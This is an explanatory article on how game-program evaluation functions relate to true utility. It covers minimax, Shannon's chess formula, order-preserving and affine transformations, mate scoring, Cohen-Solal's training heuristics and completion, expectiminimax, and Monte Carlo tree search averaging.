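# Must an evaluation function rank outcomes as the true utility does, and what happens when it only partly does?

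## What is an evaluation function, and what does it stand in for?

An evaluation function gives any position in a game a number that estimates how good the position is for one player. Programs that play chess, draughts, Othello or Go need one because they cannot follow every line of play to its end to find the result. The number stands in for that result. Game programmers have long asked how closely the two must match. The same question arises wherever a system maximises an estimate in place of the thing estimated, so it also matters to people who work on AI safety.

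### The game tree and minimax

Some games are small enough to write out in full. In one, White moves Left or Right, Black then chooses between two replies, and the game ends.

| White plays | Black replies | Result for White | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | draw | 0.5 |
| Left | b | win | 1 |
| Right | c | win | 1 |
| Right | d | loss | 0 |

This is a game tree, with the starting position at the top and one branch for each move. A ply is one move by one player, so the tree is two plies deep. The four positions at the bottom are terminal states, where the game has ended and the rules fix what each position is worth. That worth is the true utility, and the last column gives it from White's side.

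We can find White's best move by working up from the bottom of the tree. After Left, Black chooses between a draw and a loss, and takes the draw, so Left is worth 0.5 to White. After Right, Black chooses between losing and winning, and wins, so Right is worth 0. White's possible win after Right does not raise its value, because Black would have to blunder to allow it. White therefore plays Left. This procedure, called minimax, gives each position the smallest value below it if Black is to move and the largest if White is. In a deeper tree, the two steps alternate up to the top. Lecture slides from UMass (2011) define the minimax move as the one with the best achievable payoff against best play by the opponent.

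Chess has the same structure. The mathematician Claude Shannon observed this in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that founded computer chess. The game has no dice and no hidden cards, so every position falls into one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. A perfect evaluation function would therefore need only three values. A program that had one would hardly need to search. It could try each legal move and play the one that leads to the position with the highest value.

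For some games such a function exists. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. You can tell who should win by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another, and counting the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column, so whoever has to move loses. By 1950 engineers had built a machine that played Nim perfectly by this rule. Nobody knows a comparable rule for chess, and Shannon thought probably nobody ever would, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated.

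### Why the search has to stop early

Without a perfect rule, the sure way to classify a chess position is to search to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. He calculated that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though the division comes to about 10¹⁰⁶ years. Course slides from UC Irvine assume 35 moves per position and games of 100 plies, and arrive at 10¹⁵⁴ lines.

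Many of those lines pass through the same positions in a different order, so storing an answer for each position would save work, but there are still too many positions. Shannon put the number of possible chess positions at about 10⁴³, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) uses a more recent estimate of 10⁴⁷. At a billionth of a second each, going through 10⁴⁷ positions would take 3 × 10³⁰ years. Noughts and crosses, by comparison, has at most 362,880 sequences of moves, and a computer can go through all of them.

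Alpha-beta pruning can greatly shrink the search without losing accuracy, because it skips any branch that cannot change the minimax answer. Once Black has one reply that makes a White move worse than an alternative White already has, Black's other replies to that move no longer matter. Plaat shows that, in the best case, this cuts the number of leaves to about its square root, so a search of 10¹⁵⁴ leaves would still have to examine about 10⁷⁷.

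So chess programs stop short. In practice the depth of the search has to have a bound, as Helmert (2026), in *Board Games*, tells students at Basel, and evaluation functions are there to deal with the consequence. The program searches a certain number of plies, then treats whatever positions it has reached as if they were the bottom of the tree. Plaat calls them artificial leaves. Minimax itself hardly changes. The value of a position is now:

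- the evaluation function's number, if the search stops there;
- the largest value among the positions one move further on, if it is White's turn;
- the smallest such value, if it is Black's turn.

The maxima and minima are the ones from the full tree. Only the numbers at the bottom have changed, from results to estimates.

Suppose the small game above is the end of a chess game, Right captures a knight, and the program can search only one ply. Its search stops at two leaves, neither of them a finished game. An evaluation that counts pieces might give 0 for the position after Left and +3 for the one after Right. The program plays Right, and Black wins with reply d. With one more ply, the program would have reached the terminal states and chosen Left.

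In practice, a search usually reaches both finished and unfinished positions, because some lines end in checkmate or a draw before the depth limit and others don't. Oregon State University's lecture slides *Adversarial Search II* give a noughts-and-crosses example in which a win scores +100, a loss −100, and two unfinished boards 1 and 2. Minimax compares all these numbers in the same way, although the scores for the win and loss reflect known results and those for the unfinished boards are estimates.

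### Shannon's evaluation and its successors

Shannon started from what chess players already believed. A queen is worth about nine pawns, a rook five, a bishop or knight three. Mobility is good; doubled, isolated and backward pawns are weak. Put together, these maxims give a formula for a position P:

f(P) = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each small letter on the right is White's count minus Black's: k, q, r, b, n and p stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, m for legal moves, and w for pawn weaknesses. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn counts as one weakness, and a pawn that is both doubled and isolated counts as two. If White has a rook where Black has a knight, one more isolated pawn than Black and ten more legal moves, the formula gives 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which means White is ahead by the equivalent of two and a half pawns. The weights of 0.5 and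 0.1 were Shannon's rough guesses, and he left out many terms because the formula was only an illustration.

The formula gives the king 200 points to score checkmate, which it treats as the loss of the king, although both kings stay on the board for the whole game. Shannon wrote that any number larger than all the other terms together would do. A side that promoted all eight pawns to queens would have 103 points of material, and mobility could add another twenty or so, so 200 is comfortably large enough.

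Shannon illustrated how a search uses the formula by drawing a tree with three White moves and three Black replies to each, and putting an evaluation on each of the nine resulting positions. The lowest evaluations after each move were +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The calculation is the same as in the small game, but it uses estimates instead of results.

Shannon wrote that the maxims behind the formula have "only […] a kind of statistical validity", and that probably any of them could be contradicted by some position. The formula also makes sense only in quiet positions. If White has just captured Black's queen in an exchange and Black is about to recapture, White is a queen ahead for one ply, and a search that stops there returns a number nine points too high. Shannon's remedy was to follow forcing lines until the captures ran out and then apply the formula, which is also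 how human players calculate.

For decades, programmers improved evaluation functions mostly by adding terms and tuning weights. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had over 8,000 features in its evaluation, according to Oregon State University, and Plaat reports that its team spent years refining them. The top chess program, Stockfish, still used hand-designed features and hand-tuned weights when Plaat described it in early 2020. That August its developers added a small neural network of a type that Yu Nasu had proposed two years earlier for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network takes the placement of the pieces as input and outputs a number. Training adjusts its weights until its output fits the scores attached to a very large collection of example positions, without anyone specifying that a bishop is worth three pawns. Modern Go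 programs also use learned evaluations, which usually estimate the probability of winning instead of a lead in pawns or stones.

A learned evaluation is far more accurate than Shannon's, but the search uses it in the same way. The evaluation gives a number for each position where the search stops, and minimax, or another search method, treats that number as the position's value.

### What the textbook asks of an evaluation

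Most students meet the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The third edition, of 2010, set three requirements. Rohini College of Engineering & Technology's *Imperfect Real-Time Decisions*, a handout that takes its title from the relevant section of the book, has them in nearly the book's words:

1. The evaluation should put terminal states in the same order as the true utility does.
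2. The computation must not take too long.
3. For positions that are not terminal, the evaluation should correlate strongly with the actual chances of winning.

An evaluation function is meant to judge unfinished games, but it must also rank finished ones correctly, because the algorithm applies it to every position where the search stops, and some of those are checkmates and draws. If the function scored a loss above a draw, a program could search to the end of the game and still choose the loss.

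An evaluation function must be fast because the program runs it at every leaf, often millions of times for one move, and a slower function leaves less time to search deeply. With 35 legal moves in each position and no pruning, searching one ply deeper takes 35 times as much work, so an evaluation that ran 35 times slower would have to improve play at least as much as an extra ply of lookahead would. Programmers have often chosen a cruder function and a deeper search. In a game without dice, a perfect player would already know the result, so the "chances of winning" reflect the program's uncertainty, which Oregon State's slides attribute to its limited computing power.

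The fourth edition, of 2020, changed the first requirement. *Heuristic Alpha-Beta Tree Search*, from Yousef's Notes, a student's summary under the new edition's section title, records the later version. For a terminal state the evaluation must now equal the utility. For any other position it must lie somewhere between the utility of a loss and the utility of a win:

Utility(loss) ≤ Eval(s) ≤ Utility(win)

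Speed and correlation with the chances of winning stay as they were.

Equalling the utility on finished games is a stricter condition than ranking those games correctly. Shannon's formula, for example, scores checkmates near +200 or −200 and draws, in any ordinary game, somewhere between, which is the right order. But it gives a stalemate with White a queen ahead about nine points or more, and a stalemate with level material a score near zero, though both are draws and worth the same. Such a function can pass the 2010 test, which requires only the right order, but it fails the 2020 test, which requires equality. The 2010 test is enough for minimax because, as Oregon State University notes, any transformation that keeps the order of the values leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

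The limits on unfinished positions are a substantive addition, because the older list covered how finished games should compare with each other but not, directly, how they should compare with unfinished ones. An evaluation could score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and count material in pawns everywhere else. It would order the terminal states perfectly, but it would also give 9 to a position where White is a queen up, so a program using it would take the queen instead of giving checkmate. Shannon's 200 was meant to prevent this kind of error, and the fourth edition made the precaution a rule.

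### The evaluation as a proxy

Charikar and Sadigh (2019) remark in their Stanford course notes that a chess player gets no utility for capturing pieces, only for winning the game. A program with a depth limit nevertheless chooses most of its moves by material, mobility and pawn structure, or by a network's output, because it can compute those. In this sense its evaluation function is a proxy, a measurable objective that the program maximises in place of the true one.

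A proxy can be a very good guide. Players who are a knight ahead usually win, which is why the maxim exists. But the program also uses the proxy to choose its moves, and a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once people make the measure their target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the small game, the program that counted pieces played Right, won a knight, and lost the game one ply later.

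## Must the evaluation rank finished games exactly as the true utility does?

An evaluation has to give the better of two finished games the higher number, but it can give different numbers to finished games that are worth the same. Otherwise, the numbers can be almost anything.

### What a wrong order does

Suppose a program playing White has two legal moves. One gives checkmate and the other gives stalemate, which is a draw. The rules make these worth 1 and 0.5, but because of a programming error the evaluation scores the checkmate 1 and the stalemate 2. The program looks one ply ahead and chooses the stalemate because it has the higher score.

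Searching deeper can't correct an evaluation that ranks two finished games wrongly, because there are no moves left to search. An error about an unfinished position stops mattering once the search continues past it to the end of the game. But when the errors are about finished games, the more of those games a search reaches, the more of its choices depend on the faulty values.

Training with the wrong numbers doesn't help either. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), by the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel, describes a checkers program that improved its evaluation by playing. The main term in the evaluation was the program's advantage in pieces. Samuel pointed out that reversing its sign would make the program play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and that learning would then only make it better at losing them. The experimenter had to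 set the sign, which in effect helped define the task. Samuel's term scored positions in unfinished games, but the same applies to the scores of finished ones.

### Why the right order is enough

Each finished game s has a true utility u(s) and an evaluation e(s). We assume for now that the search follows every line to the end. The evaluation is order-preserving if, for any two finished games s and t, e(s) < e(t) whenever u(s) < u(t).

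An evaluation e is order-preserving exactly when the true utility u equals g(e) for some function g that never decreases. If e is order-preserving, two games with the same evaluation must have the same utility, so g exists. A game with a higher evaluation can't have a lower utility, so g never decreases. Conversely, if u = g(e) and u(s) < u(t), then e(s) < e(t), since otherwise g would give s at least as much utility as t.

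A function that never decreases passes through maxima and minima:

g(max(x, y)) = max(g(x), g(y))

g(min(x, y)) = min(g(x), g(y))

To check this, let x be the larger number. Then g(x) is at least g(y), so both sides of the first line equal g(x) and both sides of the second equal g(y). The same holds for any number of values.

At the bottom of the tree, the true utility of each position is g of its evaluation. One ply higher, minimax takes the maximum or minimum of those evaluations, and by the two equations, g of the result is the true value of that position. The same step works at every ply up to the top, where the program plays the move with the highest backed-up evaluation. Since g never decreases, no other move can have a higher true value.

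Shannon's formula gives an example. In the small game from the previous section, suppose that the draw is a stalemate with White a queen ahead, and that the three decisive games end with different amounts of material on the board:

| White plays | Black replies | Result for White | True utility u | Evaluation e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | a | draw | 0.5 | 9 |
| Left | b | win | 1 | 190 |
| Right | c | win | 1 | 205 |
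| Right | d | loss | 0 | −195 |

Here g can map anything below −100 to 0, anything above 100 to 1, and everything between to 0.5. Black's best replies leave White with 9 after Left and −195 after Right, so White plays Left. Applying g to 9 gives 0.5, which is the true value of the game. The program never computes g, and its programmer needn't know what g is. Minimax only compares numbers to find which is larger. The proof fails for a back-up rule that averages, as programs need in games with dice, because averaging also uses the sizes of the numbers.

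### Ties

The function g may be flat in places. In the example, it maps both 190 and 205 to 1, so the evaluation gives different scores to two wins with the same true utility. This is harmless because the program may prefer one win to another, but it will never choose a draw over a win.

If the evaluation merges a win and a draw by scoring both as 1, no function of that score can recover the true utility. A program choosing between a checkmate and a drawing move must then break a tie. If it keeps the first of the tied moves on its list, it wins only if the checkmate comes first, and otherwise it draws.

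Oregon State University's slides allow "any monotonic transformation of the evaluation function", a rule that is therefore too loose. It is right for transformations that always give a larger number a larger result. But the mathematical term "monotonic" also covers a function that turns every number into zero, which would leave the program choosing at random, and one that reverses every sign, which would make it play to lose.

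Splitting ties does take some extra search time. If some wins score higher than others, a search that has found a forced win has to keep looking for a better one, whereas it could stop there if every win scored the same.

### When a wrong order does no harm

Suppose the evaluation in the same small game scores a draw 2, a win 1 and a loss 0. Black's replies now leave White with 1 after Left and 0 after Right, so White still plays Left, which is correct. The program wrongly predicts that Black will choose reply b and lose, but this error doesn't change White's move because Left is better than Right under both the evaluation and the true utility.

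So an evaluation that gets the order wrong can still choose correctly in some trees, but not in all of them. Suppose that t is a better result than s but the evaluation scores t no higher than s. In a tree where White has two moves, one ending the game in s and the other in t, the program either chooses s or scores the two equally and may choose s. An evaluation that is certain to find a best move in every tree must therefore preserve every strict preference in the true utility. Together with the earlier proof, this shows that being order-preserving is both necessary and sufficient for searches that reach the end of the game.

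A particular game may require less, because its rules don't produce every possible tree. Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, has no draws, so the evaluation only has to put wins above losses. In chess, the evaluation also has to rank draws correctly, because positions where one move mates and another stalemates are common.

The textbook's 2010 requirement of the same order is thus slightly too strict if "the same" includes ties.

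### Finished and unfinished positions on one scale

The proof assumed that every line reached the end of the game. With a depth limit, minimax also compares finished games with estimates, so ranking the finished games correctly is no longer enough.

Suppose a program scores draws as 0 and scores unfinished positions by material, counted in pawns. Adding 5 to the score of every finished game keeps those games in the same order, but the program will now take an immediate draw, scored 5, over a position where it is four pawns ahead. Adding a constant is safe only if it is added to every position in the tree.

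No unfinished position should score as high as a win or as low as a loss. The textbook's fourth edition allows an unfinished position to score the same as a win, but equal scores of this kind can lead a program to lose the game. A careful programmer therefore keeps estimates strictly between the scores for a loss and a win. Stockfish clips its estimates just short of the scores it reserves for proven wins and losses.

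Draws, in the middle of the scale, are harder to handle because a program that can draw by repeating the position has to compare that draw with its estimate for playing on. If its estimates are too low, it will take draws in positions it could have won, even if it ranks every finished game correctly. Jens Christensen and Richard Korf later proposed a separate condition for accurate estimates, that the value stay constant along best play.

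### Why chess programs prefer quick mates

Suppose White can checkmate immediately, or make a waiting move and checkmate on the next turn whatever Black does. A three-ply search finds both wins. If the evaluation scores every checkmate as 1, the two moves tie, and the program may play the waiting move. On the next turn it has a similar choice and may wait again. Each waiting move is correct by minimax because it keeps a forced win, but the program can repeat this forever without winning.

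This doesn't contradict the proof. If the rules limit the length of a game, a search to the end would include the lines where White waits too long, score them as draws and avoid them in time. Chess has such a limit, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. But that is a hundred plies, and a normal search doesn't reach the draw until the count has almost run out.

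Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, reported something very similar in *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a post on a programmers' forum. He had been testing Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. It outplayed Stockfish in the middlegame, but in won endgames it gave away pieces for nothing, and it played properly and won only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. Leela estimates its chances of winning instead of searching for a proven mate, but the effect is much the same when every sensible move looks almost certain to win.

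This was one programmer's impression, but Leela's developers knew of the problem. In May 2020, Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced the next version, which added support for a "moves left head". This extra network output predicts how many plies remain in the game, according to *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021). The developers hoped the search could use the prediction to take the shorter route to a win, and so reduce what they called "shuffling".

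Samuel described this difficulty in early work on machine learning in games, using the example of two kings against one in draughts, which is nearly always a win for the side with two. Once the program had stored all the variations with winning scores, every move it considered led to a won position, although only one might lead directly to the win. Samuel therefore reduced the size of a score slightly each time it moved up a ply, so that the program chose the shorter of two wins and the longer of two losses. He called this a sense of direction and wrote that several early attempts at learning had failed because they lacked it.

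Subtracting a small amount from a win's score for each ply breaks ties between wins, and is safe as long as a slow win still scores higher than a draw. If a win scores 1 and a draw 0, a deduction of 0.01 per ply makes a win 100 plies away score the same as a draw, and any slower win score lower. The deduction per ply, multiplied by the length in plies of the longest line the search can reach, must be less than the gap between a win and the next-best outcome.

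In the forum thread *Mate Score*, tomitank quoted the code of Stockfish 8, which gives checkmate a value of 32,000 and adjusts it by one point per ply. Mate on the third ply scores 31,997 and mate on the fifth scores 31,995. A side that is going to be mated scores −31,996 if it happens on the fourth ply and −31,990 on the tenth, so it holds out as long as it can.

Stockfish gives a separate band of scores to wins it finds in endgame tablebases, which are databases of solved positions with few pieces. According to its documentation, since version 16 it has reported such a win as 200.00 pawns, minus 0.01 for each ply before the search reaches the solved position, so a score of 199.50 means that position is 50 plies away. The documentation page *Syzygy tablebases* describes what happens when the position on the board is itself in the database. Stockfish first discards every move that would spoil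 the result, taking the fifty-move rule into account, and then searches the remaining moves for the shortest mate.

### Training on more than wins and losses

If splitting ties is safe, a programmer can use the spare room to give a learning program more information. Cohen-Solal (2020), in *Learning to Play Two-Player Perfect-Information Games without Knowledge*, tried this with programs that learn by playing against themselves. Such programs usually score a finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and train a network to predict the value that search returns. Cohen-Solal replaced these three numbers with what the paper calls a reinforcement heuristic, which is any order-preserving score for finished games. It tested several:

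- **Score** is the final score, in games that have one. In Othello this is the difference in pieces.
- **Depth** makes a win worth more the sooner it comes and a loss less bad the later it comes. One version subtracts the length of the game and another divides by it.
- **Mobility** is the winner's average number of legal moves per turn divided by the loser's, with a minus sign if the first player lost.
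- **Presence** is the difference in pieces, but never less than 1 for a win or more than −1 for a loss.

The limits in the last of these keep finished games in the right order. Without them, a player who won with fewer pieces than the opponent would get a negative score, as if they had lost.

Each version trained for 48 hours, and Cohen-Solal ran the experiment 48 times. The resulting evaluations played each other, looking only one ply ahead. The table gives the percentage of games each version won against the others. A dash means the heuristic made no sense for the game or duplicated another.

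| Game | Win/draw/loss | Score | Depth, subtracting | Depth, dividing | Mobility | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average where tested | 40.3 | 69.1 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Othello | 49.8 | 70.6 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 18.5 | – |
| Hex | 33.3 | – | 66.1 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Clobber | 43.7 | – | 47.0 | 49.8 | 53.5 | – |
| Outer Open Gomoku | 33.0 | – | 41.4 | 74.4 | – | – |
| Amazons | 36.8 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 | – |
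| Breakthrough | 39.0 | – | 69.5 | 40.4 | 43.9 | 48.5 |
| Santorini | 42.7 | – | 59.7 | 46.6 | 43.3 | – |
| Surakarta | 33.5 | 68.9 | 43.1 | 35.3 | 55.6 | – |
| Lines of Action | 50.9 | – | 57.1 | 46.8 | 53.7 | 44.0 |

The plain scores for win, draw and loss came last in seven of the nine games. In the three games with a natural score, that score did best by a wide margin. In the other games, one of the depth versions usually did best. According to Cohen-Solal, depth helps because a program's estimates are more accurate near the end of the game, so a program that aims to finish quickly takes fewer risks, and because a shorter game gives an opponent in trouble fewer chances to recover.

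In Othello, the mobility heuristic preserves the order of wins, draws and losses like the others, yet the programs that trained on it won 18.5% of their games, against 49.8% for those with the plain scores. The proof shows that an order-preserving score leaves perfect play unchanged, but these programs were far from perfect play, and nearly every number they compared was a network's estimate for an unfinished position. Changing the scores of finished games changed the estimates the network learned, which helped in most cases but did a lot of harm in this one.

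### Keeping proven results apart from estimates

Finer scores also bring back the problem of the shared scale. With the plain scores, the output function of Cohen-Solal's networks kept every estimate between −1 and 1, so no unfinished position could outrank a win. With the finer scores, the output was unbounded. A program might prove that one move wins with a score of 3, estimate another at 12, and play the second, giving up a certain win.

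Cohen-Solal's repair, called completion, gives each position a pair of numbers. The first is 1 for a proven win, −1 for a proven loss, and 0 for a draw or anything not yet proven. The second is the ordinary value, from the finer scores and the network. The program compares the first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. The proven win is now (1, 3) and the other move (0, 12), so the program takes the win. Stockfish likewise puts the true result from the tablebases ahead of everything else.

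Completion matters even more for the search that Cohen-Solal uses, unbounded best-first minimax. This algorithm repeatedly extends whichever line currently has the best value, instead of searching every line to a fixed depth. Suppose one move ends the game in a draw, worth 0, and the network evaluates the position after the other move at −0.2, although White can force a win from there. The algorithm follows the drawing move because 0 is higher, but the game is over and there is nothing to extend, so the values stay the same and it repeats this choice without ever searching the winning move further. Cohen-Solal (2026) points out in *Completeness of Unbounded Best-First Minimax and Descent Minimax* that the basic algorithm can therefore miss a winning strategy even with infinite time.

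With completion, the search skips positions whose result it has already settled, so it would turn to the other move. Cohen-Solal proved that this is enough for the search to eventually find the true minimax result. Each round either adds a new position to the tree or settles one already there, and the game has finitely many positions, so the search must eventually settle the one at the top. This holds however bad the network's estimates are, because in the end they affect only the order in which the search explores. It does depend on getting the results of finished games right.

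When time is limited, the benefit of completion varies greatly between games. Cohen-Solal played the algorithm with completion against the same algorithm without it in 22 games, with ten seconds a move and about 2,700 matches per game. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the average gain from completion was 6.34%. The gain was 55% in Ataxx and 28% in Othello on the usual 8×8 board, but the difference was no more than 2% in twelve of the games, including chess.

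*On some improvements to Unbounded Minimax* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2025) describes an earlier test of a program with no exact results at all. The program used its learned evaluation, which normally scores only unfinished positions, to score finished games as well. It also had to run without completion, which needs proven results, so the fair comparison is with a version that lacked only completion. Both versions played the full program in the same 22 games, and the table gives their average scores for some of those games.

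| Game | Without completion | Without completion or exact results |
|---|---|---|
| Xiangqi (Chinese chess) | −11% | −89% |
| Go, 9×9 | −1% | −37% |
| Arimaa | −11% | −33% |
| Chess | 0% | −19% |
| Othello, 8×8 | −17% | −14% |
| Hex, 11×11 | 1% | 1% |
| Mean of all 22 games | −5.03% | −13.13% |

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave call the overall loss slight and recommend exact results unless they take a lot of computation. But the loss was uneven across games. The first four games in the table account for about nine-tenths of the extra loss, and a score of −89% in Xiangqi means losing nearly every game. A learned score might do this damage by ranking finished games wrongly against each other or against unfinished ones, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

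The difference between Hex and chess probably has to do with how easily a network can recognise a finished game. In Hex, the winner has an unbroken chain of stones from one side of the board to the other. In chess and Xiangqi, moving one piece by one square can turn a checkmate into a position where the king escapes, and a network that gives similar boards similar numbers will tend not to distinguish the two clearly. An exact test in chess takes very little computation, because listing a side's legal moves shows whether it has any.

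## When is the right order not enough?

The right order is enough if a program only compares values, but if it averages them, the distances between the values matter too. Programs have to average in games with dice, where a move can lead to several results with different probabilities. Many chess and Go programs also average, although those games have no dice.

### Averaging over dice rolls

In backgammon a player rolls two dice before each move, so the value of a position depends on rolls that haven't happened yet. A game tree can include a roll as a chance node, a point where neither player chooses and each branch has a known probability. Expectiminimax, which Donald Michie proposed in 1966, extends minimax to chance nodes by multiplying the value of each branch by its probability and adding up the results.

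In an example from Oregon State University, a player can take a gamble with a 90% chance of +10 and a 10% chance of −50, which is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The player's other move lets the opponent choose between a certain −2 and an even chance of +10 or −12, which averages −1. The opponent would choose −2, so that move is worth −2 and the player should take the gamble. If we change the −50 to −150, the results stay in the same order, but the gamble is now worth −6 and the player should choose the other move.

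Smaill (2008), in *Fundamentals of Artificial Intelligence*, gives students at Edinburgh an example in which only the labels change. Each of two moves leads to one result nine times in ten and to another one time in ten:

| Move | Result with 90% probability | Result with 10% probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2.1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| A, relabelled | 20 | 30 | 21 |
| B, relabelled | 1 | 400 | 40.9 |

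The new labels replace 1, 2, 3 and 4 with 1, 20, 30 and 400. The order is the same, but the best move changes from A to B. The proof for minimax relied on getting the same result whether values are relabelled before or after taking a maximum. This doesn't hold for averages. Move B averages 1.3 on the old scale. Since 1.3 is between 1 and 2, an order-preserving relabelling would put it between 1 and 20, but the average of B's new labels is 40.9.

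*Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games* (Weld, 2016) also reverses the choice between two gambles, this time by squaring their payoffs. An even chance of 0 or 40 averages 20, while an even chance of 20 or 30 averages 25, so the second gamble is better. After squaring, the averages are 800 and 650, so the first looks better. If an opponent rather than chance picked the result, the second option would be better both before and after squaring, because its worst case would be 20 rather than 0 before squaring and 400 rather than 0 after.

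Backgammon programs depend heavily on getting these sizes right because they can't search far. There are 21 different rolls of two dice and about 20 legal moves for each, so looking ahead four moves, with three rolls between them, means considering nearly 1.5 billion positions. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM, looked only two plies ahead, according to Smaill, but played at about world-champion level because its evaluation was so good.

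### Which changes of scale are safe

A positive affine transformation multiplies every value by the same positive number and adds the same constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Suppose that the evaluation is e = au + b, where u is the true utility and a is positive. If a move leads to results with utilities u₁, u₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, its average evaluation is

p₁(au₁ + b) + p₂(au₂ + b) + … = a(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …) + b

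because the probabilities add up to 1. The average has therefore changed in the same way as the individual values. Maxima and minima also change in this way, since the transformation preserves order. By working up the tree, we find that every position's value is a times its true value plus b, so the best move stays the same.

No other transformation is safe for every gamble. To see this, put the worst result at utility 0 and the best at 1, and take a result s with utility 0.4. A gamble with a 40% chance of the best result and a 60% chance of the worst is worth exactly as much as s. If the evaluation scored s above the gamble, we could raise the 40% very slightly, and the program would still choose s although the gamble was now better. If it scored s below the gamble, lowering the 40% slightly would cause the opposite mistake. So e(s) must equal 0.4 × e(best) + 0.6 × e(worst). The same argument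 works for any other utility and gives

e(s) = e(worst) + u(s) × (e(best) − e(worst))

which is a positive affine transformation of u. The argument uses gambles with every possible probability. A particular game offers only some of them, so small departures from the formula may do no harm there.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used gambles like these to define utility in 1944. They considered someone who can compare any two gambles and whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions. One condition is that the preferences aren't circular. Weld points out that a person who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent for each swap and end up with the original item and less money. Another is that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one the person prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a person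 chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function, and that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation. If the person chose only between outcomes that were sure to happen, we could learn the order of the utilities but not the distances between them.

This is one reason for the stricter condition in the 2020 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which requires the evaluation of a finished game to equal its utility. Expectiminimax needs the two to be equal, except that they can be on different scales.

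If a game can only be won or lost, an evaluation that gives one number to all wins and a lower number to all losses is a positive affine transformation of the true utility. The relative sizes of the gaps between values can be wrong only when there is a third value, either because the game has draws or because the evaluation scores some wins or losses differently from others.

### What a draw is worth

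Suppose a chess player can either force a draw or play on with a 45% chance of winning and a 55% chance of losing. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, playing on is worth 0.45, which is better than a draw worth 0.4 but worse than a draw worth 0.5. A minimax search to the end of the game would make the same choice with either draw value.

The right value for a draw depends on what the player is trying to achieve. Most chess tournaments give half a point for a draw. Some have given three points for a win and one for a draw, which makes a draw worth a third of a win, so our player should play on. A player who must win the last game to take the title should treat a draw as no better than a loss.

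AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, scores a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. These scores are a positive affine transformation of the 0, 0.5 and 1 that most tournaments award, so AlphaZero values draws as those tournaments do. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, assumed Go had no draws and so could maximise its probability of winning. Chess does have draws, so it needed a different objective. A position with a 40% chance of a win and a 60% chance of a draw is worth 0.7 of a point, while one with even chances of a win and a loss is worth only 0.5, yet a program that maximised its probability of winning would choose the second. The difference matters because draws are common at this level of play. AlphaZero drew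 72 of its 100 match games against Stockfish.

*On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) notes that a program that treats draws as losses also fails to play for a draw when it evaluates a position as unwinnable, because it scores draws and losses the same. The paper's remedy is to calculate two sets of values, one that counts draws as wins for the first player and one that counts them as wins for the second.

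The network can also predict separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so that the program can apply whatever value for a draw the tournament requires. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses a similar kind of prediction because the rewards in its version of AlphaZero change during training. The reward for a result depends on where it falls in the distribution of results, so a network that had learned to predict the reward directly would soon be out of date. Basing rewards on this distribution avoids having to choose the sizes of the rewards by hand, but how often each result occurs has no necessary connection with how much better one result is than another.

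### How Monte Carlo tree search averages

AlphaZero gets its averages from a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Earlier programs had estimated a position by playing many random games from it and averaging the results. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, combined this with a growing search tree. AlphaZero replaces the random games with a neural network's estimate, and builds its tree by repeating three steps:

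1. Follow moves down from the current position until the search reaches a position it hasn't evaluated.
2. Add this position to the tree and get its value from the network, or from the rules if the game is over.
3. Include the value in the average for every position on the path back to the top.

After hundreds or thousands of repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

In the first step, the search has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses the same basic method, follows the move with the highest value of

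V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

where V is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gives to the move before any search, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often it has tried all the moves from that position together. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the search keeps returning to neglected moves but spends most of its time on those with good averages.

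Suppose Black has two replies, one leaving White with a value of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. Minimax gives the position 0.2. A search that averages the values it finds gives 0.5 if it has tried each reply five times, and 0.212 if it has tried Black's better reply 980 times out of 1,000. As the search concentrates on the best replies, its averages approach the minimax value. With unlimited time, only how the finished games are ranked would matter. With limited time, the average still includes lines that a good opponent would avoid, and the sizes of their values affect the choice of move.

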